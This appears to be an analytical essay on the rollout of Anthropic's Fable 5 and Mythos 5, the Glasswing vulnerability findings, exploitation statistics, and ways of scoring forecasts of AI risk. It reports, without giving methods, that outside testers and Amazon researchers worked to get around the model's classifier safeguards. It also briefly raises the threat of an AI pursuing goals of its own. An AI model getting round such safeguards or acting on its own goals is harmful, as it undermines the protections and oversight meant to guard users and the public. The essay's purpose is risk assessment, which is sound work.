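On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests, and if one concerns cybersecurity or certain other subjects, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards and found no method that worked generally, although the AI Security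 Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, because Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. A US official confirmed the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

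*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. This suggests that the bypass was minor, and it means that some of what Anthropic's classifiers blocked was already available elsewhere.

Anthropic has since widened access to the less restricted models. In August it added Mythos 5 to a security product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

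### Necessary caution or hype?

The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day it was announced, in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). A week later, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), he wrote that the AI Security Institute's independent analysis backed up Anthropic's claims. The analysis supports the claims about the model's abilities, but not those about the damage Anthropic feared.

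The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of hype. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, tested a similar suspicion by counting entries in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. In April he found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 442 by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's entries. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442. Garrity concluded that the evidence did not support the "danger narrative".

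Attackers exploit about 1.4% of all catalogued flaws, so one would expect about six of the 442 to be exploited. Two is fewer, but with such small numbers the difference could be chance. The comparison also does not test Anthropic's warning, because a defender found and reported these flaws first. Anthropic was worried about flaws that attackers would find first with a similar model, and those would not carry Anthropic's name in the catalogue.

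Garrity was right that Anthropic offered little public evidence in April for "thousands" of serious flaws, but there is more now. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the findings from Anthropic's scans and judged 94.2% of them valid, or about 6,000. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German technology site, notes that this rate covers only 17% of all the findings and counts duplicates as valid. It also cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Even at the lower rate, about 3,000 of the confirmed findings would be serious.

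But results for a single project can be much worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos in May. After hours of checking, he confirmed only one, a low-severity flaw.

### Recorded and exploited flaws in 2026

VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. The share of entries that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4%.

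A steady share can sound reassuring, but it is a share of a much larger total:

2025: 48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 670 exploited flaws
2026, to mid-November: 100,222 × 0.014 ≈ 1,400 exploited flaws

With seven weeks of 2026 left, VulnCheck had counted 1,363 exploited flaws, about twice as many as in all of 2025.

Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of such statistics, warns against dividing exploited flaws by recorded ones. More organisations may now add entries to the catalogue, so part of its growth reflects extra reporting. Comparing counts of exploited flaws directly is safer. Google's threat researchers, who use a narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing,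 but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%. The counts differ because the researchers define exploitation differently, but all have risen.

None of this shows that models like Mythos caused the increase. Google's researchers found that attackers were mainly getting faster at exploiting flaws that developers had already disclosed, and saw no surge in attacks on previously unknown ones. They thought attackers might be using AI to analyse software updates and work out which flaws had been fixed, a task that does not require a model as capable as Mythos. In July a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026).

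### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A software flaw exists before anyone records it, so a longer list of known flaws may mean that defenders are catching up. Suppose a widely used program contains 1,000 hidden flaws, and attackers would find and exploit 2% of them, or 20, in a year. If defenders find 400 first and publish them with fixes, attackers can expect to find and exploit only 12 of the remaining 600. But they will also exploit some of the 400 on computers without the fixes. If they exploit 1.4% of the 400, the total is about 18, slightly fewer than before. If they exploit 3%, the total is 24, and publication has made the first year worse. In later years, the 400 flaws are gone from every updated computer.

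The benefit therefore depends on how quickly people write and install fixes. Google's researchers described a flaw that was found by an AI agent and reported responsibly. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more were within a week.

Anthropic has found vulnerabilities much faster than they have been fixed. The May figures below come from a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

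| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the proportion of flaws with a fix doubled. Garrity's lower figure of 217 fixes, reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), comes from a separate public list that Anthropic keeps. According to KIberblick, the 629 also include fixes by projects that never replied to Anthropic's report. Neither figure includes the fixes that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners made in their own products, which may be the larger part of Glasswing's work.

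Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and each report of a flaw takes time to check. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of minor flaws only in public, partly so that more people can help. Anthropic is also short of reviewers, and has confirmed flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report.

The backlog also limits how much credit the nine-week delay deserves. Six weeks into the delay, open-source developers had fixed fewer than 100 of the reported flaws. Unless partners fixed far more in private, Fable 5's safeguards probably did more than the delay to keep the remaining flaws from attackers.

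### Provisional verdict

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim about what Mythos Preview could do, at least against weakly defended systems. The forecast of severe damage cannot be tested yet. Anthropic expected exploited flaws to become more common, and they are now about twice as common, but a count of flaws does not measure damage. *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (Wilson, 2026) makes a related point that a count of fixes means little because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others.

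Investigations of individual attacks would do most to change this verdict. In November a Fortune headline reported a cybersecurity expert's warning of a "vulnpocalypse" after four major American systems broke in six days. If investigators traced damage on that scale to flaws attackers had found with a frontier model, that would support the forecast. A sharp rise in attacks on flaws unknown to developers would also support it, because it would suggest that attackers were using AI to find new flaws themselves. If such attacks and the losses from cybercrime stayed flat for a year or two after models as capable as Mythos became available without safeguards, the forecast would look wrong.

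To judge whether Glasswing helped, researchers could track exploited flaws, starting with data from before April 2026, in products whose makers had early access to Mythos and in similar products whose makers did not. If the first group improved more, Anthropic could reasonably claim that its precaution had prevented some attacks.

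## What the record can and cannot say about present risk estimates

Nobody can yet tell whether Anthropic's forecast of severe damage from cyberattacks, or most other warnings about frontier models, will prove accurate. In the meantime, one way to judge them is by how often similar warnings came true in the past, a frequency called the base rate.

In an invented example, a reader finds six past alarms about AI and decides that one of them proved right. The obvious estimate for the next alarm is one in six, or 17%. But this method breaks down with so few cases. If none of the six had proved right, it would put the chance for the seventh at exactly zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this. If s out of n past alarms proved right, the chance for the next one is

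(s + 1) / (n + 2)

which here gives (1 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 25%. The rule assumes that, before anyone looks at the cases, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

| Invented record | Calculation | Chance for the next alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Six alarms, one of which proved right | 2/8 | 25% |
| The same, plus a seventh that failed | 2/9 | 22% |
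| The same, plus a seventh that proved right | 3/9 | 33% |
| Six alarms, with one failure reclassified as a success | 3/8 | 38% |
| Six alarms, with the only success reclassified as a failure | 1/8 | 13% |

One disputed verdict can therefore halve the estimate or raise it by half. Even if everyone agrees on the verdicts, six cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 58%. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Someone whose prior belief was equivalent to having seen ten alarms, one of which proved right, would get (1 + 1) / (10 + 6), or about 13%, from the same six cases.

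A base rate is only a starting point for an estimate, which should then change with evidence about the particular claim. The calculation is easiest in odds. A chance of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. If evidence is four times as likely to appear when the harm is coming as when it is not, it multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 3, or about 57%. The British government's tests of Mythos are evidence of this kind, but it is a matter of judgement whether they should multiply the odds by 4 or by 1.2.

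### Why famous failures are a biased sample

Suppose that critics issue 40 warnings in one year and 10 of them come true. Ten years later, a journalist remembers 12 of the 30 warnings that failed, because they made headlines, and only one of the 10 that came true, because the other nine harms now seem too obvious to count as predictions. Laplace's rule puts the chance that a new warning will come true at 2/15, or 13%, using the journalist's list and 11/42, or 26%, using the full one. A longer list with the same bias would make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

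Someone who collects only famous warnings that proved wrong will miss accurate but less famous ones, such as the warning about sexual deepfakes. A campaigner who collects only warnings that governments wrongly ignored makes the opposite mistake. Forecasting tournaments largely avoid both mistakes because the organisers write down every question before anyone knows the answers.

### Scored forecasts of AI progress

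In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Some of the 169 participants were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of forecasting world events. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had thought the actual results on AI were unlikely.

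| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

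The four surprises in the same direction probably all happened because language models improved faster than expected, so they count for little more than one forecasting error. The forecasters were not too cautious about technology in general. They expected machines that take carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that assumed nothing would change.

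Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared recent forecasts, including his own, with results. In August 2025, he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, the median guess among more than 1,000 surveyed AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

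Other forecasters were more accurate or overestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of fixing real software bugs. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the estimate to 75%.

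The forecasts that underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve came mainly from academic experts and generalist forecasters. People who expected rapid change were roughly right or expected advances too early, but their success in a period of fast progress doesn't show that they would have noticed a slowdown.

### Biological risk, in tests and in a laboratory

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's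 o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts' answers, taken at face value, implied that the risk was now five times their baseline. But the written test measures knowledge, and making a virus also takes practical skill. The nonprofit Active Site tested that skill in a randomised trial in 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to try three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models, several of which had their biological safeguards removed.

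Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results.

| Group | Median forecast of novices completing all three tasks | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

Virologists overestimated the most, predicting 40% for the group with AI, while superforecasters predicted 16%. The actual percentages correspond to about five successes in the first group and four in the second. With so few successes, the true rate with AI could be from about 2% to 13%. This range excludes the median forecast, but AI could still have nearly doubled the novices' chances.

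Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it, and the rest left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of this size is reasonable. The trial weakened the case for one way AI could lead to an epidemic, but it tested models from mid-2025 and gave its novices only eight weeks.

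### Too slow on abilities, too strong on effects?

The biology results suggest that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate what it will do to society. The 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, fits this pattern. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had foreseen chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and AI assistants. He had also forecast a surge of AI propaganda and an internet that AI had helped divide into separate ideological worlds. He said of the propaganda forecast, "I think I basically missed this." Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that this is typical because extending a trend line works for abilities, but there is no such line for politics or culture.

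Several forecasts don't fit so neatly.

| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 (survey scored by Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the rate of late 2025 (same survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
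| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem in 2025 (same survey) | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |
| Novices completing laboratory tasks with AI (Parry and colleagues) | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |

Forecasters badly underestimated revenue, which is one of AI's effects on society. Kokotajlo also underestimated how many people would use chatbots in 2026. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

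A narrower pattern fits the record better. Forecasters underestimated AI's abilities and how quickly people would buy and use it, but overestimated how much that use would change opinions, votes or what amateurs can do in a laboratory. The forecast about sexual deepfakes was correct, and that harm did not depend on changing anyone's opinion. But it is easy to fit a pattern to known outcomes, so researchers need to test this one on forecasts that cannot be scored yet.

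### Twenty-four forecasts for 2030

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide one set of present risk estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts three times between September and November 2025, showing them each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts familiar with it divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

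If governments and companies took no new precautions, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information that AI spreads by accident. With "pragmatic" precautions, which the researchers deliberately left vague, all 24 averages fell, but none dropped below 5%.

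These figures are high, and several features of the study may have raised them. Many of the experts had volunteered, and they rated only risks in their own fields. A few very worried people can also raise an average a lot. Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and note that forecasting platforms agree only to within a factor of ten.

The threshold for catastrophe will also cause arguments in 2030. Anthropic's rough estimate puts the cost of cybercrime at $500 billion a year. If losses add up over time, AI would need to cause only 4% of them to count as catastrophic:

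0.04 × $500 billion × 5 years = $100 billion

A scorer who counts only single disasters could look at the same five years and find no catastrophe.

Even so, the study can be scored as a whole. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance that none of them became catastrophic without new precautions would be at most

0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 11%

But one disaster could cause several of these harms, and if they all tended to occur together, the chance of seeing none could be as high as 79%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be some evidence against the experts' estimates but would not refute them. If the narrower pattern holds, the estimate for false information will turn out to be more exaggerated than the one for cyberattacks.

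### "AI as normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who examined the 78 election deepfakes of 2024, have a theory of why AI's social effects lag behind its abilities. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously, but through products that people and organisations adopted over time. In slides of the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products built on it, their early use, and society's adaptation. He argues that testing a model doesn't show whether a product based on it will be useful.

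The same reasoning applies to harm. A hospital that considers letting AI prescribe drugs has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors, and each of them may notice a fault before it hurts many patients. On this view, a long process follows a frightening test result, which gives institutions time to respond.

The strongest evidence for the theory is that so many forecasts failed in the way it predicts, with AI gaining an ability but the expected change in outcomes not following. The laboratory trial is a good example. The revenue figures are evidence against the theory, since they show that at least the early stages can happen very quickly. Institutions also slow harmful uses less than useful ones, because criminals do not need a regulator's approval. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not cover present harms such as deepfakes.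 Grok's sexualised images spread within days because millions of people already had the product.

The theory that AI is a normal technology is also hard to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They concede that their worldview may seem almost tautological, though they say the same of the rival one. They found it strange that interest in their earlier essay rose when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since their case had never depended on whether one model was impressive. A fair test would track how long a proven ability takes to cause measurable harm, and whether that time is getting shorter.

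### Harms with no track record

The rival worldview holds that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that these systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams (2026), a sceptic, sets out these claims in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* and warns against dismissing them, partly because some of their supporters have impressive forecasting records. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if true, this is not evidence against the essay.

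A better argument is that the old cases are the wrong comparison. Feeds, GPT-2 and deepfakes did harm only through what people chose to do with them, so harmful use depended on enough people being willing. An AI system that pursues goals of its own could put its capabilities to harmful use without them. If so, the shortage of competent propagandists in 2019 doesn't help predict what such a system would do.

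Some harms could also happen only once. If capable chatbots have existed for four years and none has started a nuclear war, Laplace's rule puts the chance of one doing so in the fifth year at 1/6, or 17%. The rule would give the same answer for something far less plausible, such as a chatbot starting an ice age. When the event has never happened, the answer comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption. Human extinction is a more extreme case, because nobody would be left to record that the warnings were right.

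These arguments show that the failure of past alarms is weak evidence against claims of this kind. But they are not evidence for the claims, and someone could use them to defend any prediction against any record of past failures. Supporters can answer this objection by forecasting what should happen before the predicted harm, such as how much of their research AI companies will have handed over to AI by a given date.

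A forecaster's general skill also doesn't settle whether their risk estimates are right. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks. Kokotajlo's record is a reason to take his views on AI's abilities seriously, but it gives less support to his views on how governments will respond.

### When a small probability justifies a precaution

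A harm need not be likely to be worth preventing. The expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and Saeri and colleagues cite an international standard for risk management that ranks risks in roughly this way. A precaution is worth its cost if

(probability without it − probability with it) × size of the loss > cost

The 2025 biology survey supplies numbers for an example. If AI let half of all non-experts make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against users who try to get round the safeguards, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Counting only the minimum number of deaths, the two measures would save

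(0.0125 − 0.004) × 100,000 = 850 lives a year on average

A society willing to spend $10 million to save a life should be willing to pay up to $8.5 billion a year for safeguards such as DNA screening, even though there would probably be no epidemic in any given year without them. If the chance that AI will give amateurs the ability to start an epidemic is only 10%, the figure drops to $850 million. DNA screening might well cost less than that.

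Expected-loss calculations can justify almost anything when the assumed loss is large enough. Suppose an activist claims that publishing a certain model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected loss is 8,000 lives. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives. No evidence could show which probability is right, so the policy would in effect depend on which number someone chose.

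Advocates of a precaution may also count the whole probability of a harm when the precaution would remove only a tenth of it, or ignore the harm that the precaution does. Keeping a model from the public can delay a medical discovery or stop a volunteer from finding a software flaw before a criminal does. Those losses are uncertain too, and they deserve the same scrutiny as the harms that the precaution is meant to prevent. Companies also have a temptation to present a rule as protection against catastrophe because it may keep out competitors.

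A probability is worth multiplying only if it is based on something that evidence could change, such as a trial, a count of past cases or a panel whose past forecasts have been scored. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well particular precautions would work or what they would cost, so their percentages alone cannot justify any specific rule.

### A form for stating a risk claim

Most of the vague past warnings would have been easier to judge if the people who made them had written down six things. The table lists these for one current claim, the chance of a major human-caused outbreak, using Parry and colleagues' definitions and results.

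| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | A human-caused disease outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage |
| Date | During 2028 |
| Probability | 0.2%, the median of 65 forecasters after they saw the trial's results |
| Link most in doubt | Harmful use: whether AI enables someone without training to do the laboratory work |
| Measure | The share of novices who complete the three laboratory tasks with current AI models, compared with novices who have only the internet |
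| Result that would lower the estimate | No difference between the groups, in a trial large enough to rule out a doubling of the success rate |

The last two rows matter because whether an outbreak occurs will be very weak evidence about the risk. The chance that 2028 passes without such an outbreak is 99.8% if the true risk is 0.2%, and still 98% if the risk is ten times higher. The event also includes laboratory accidents unrelated to AI, so an outbreak would not prove the warning right without an investigation of its cause.

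We could learn much more from a new trial. The forecasters raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7% when asked to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. But their median forecast for the success rate with AI was only 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. A trial as large as the first could detect a jump to 25%, but ruling out a doubling would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many.
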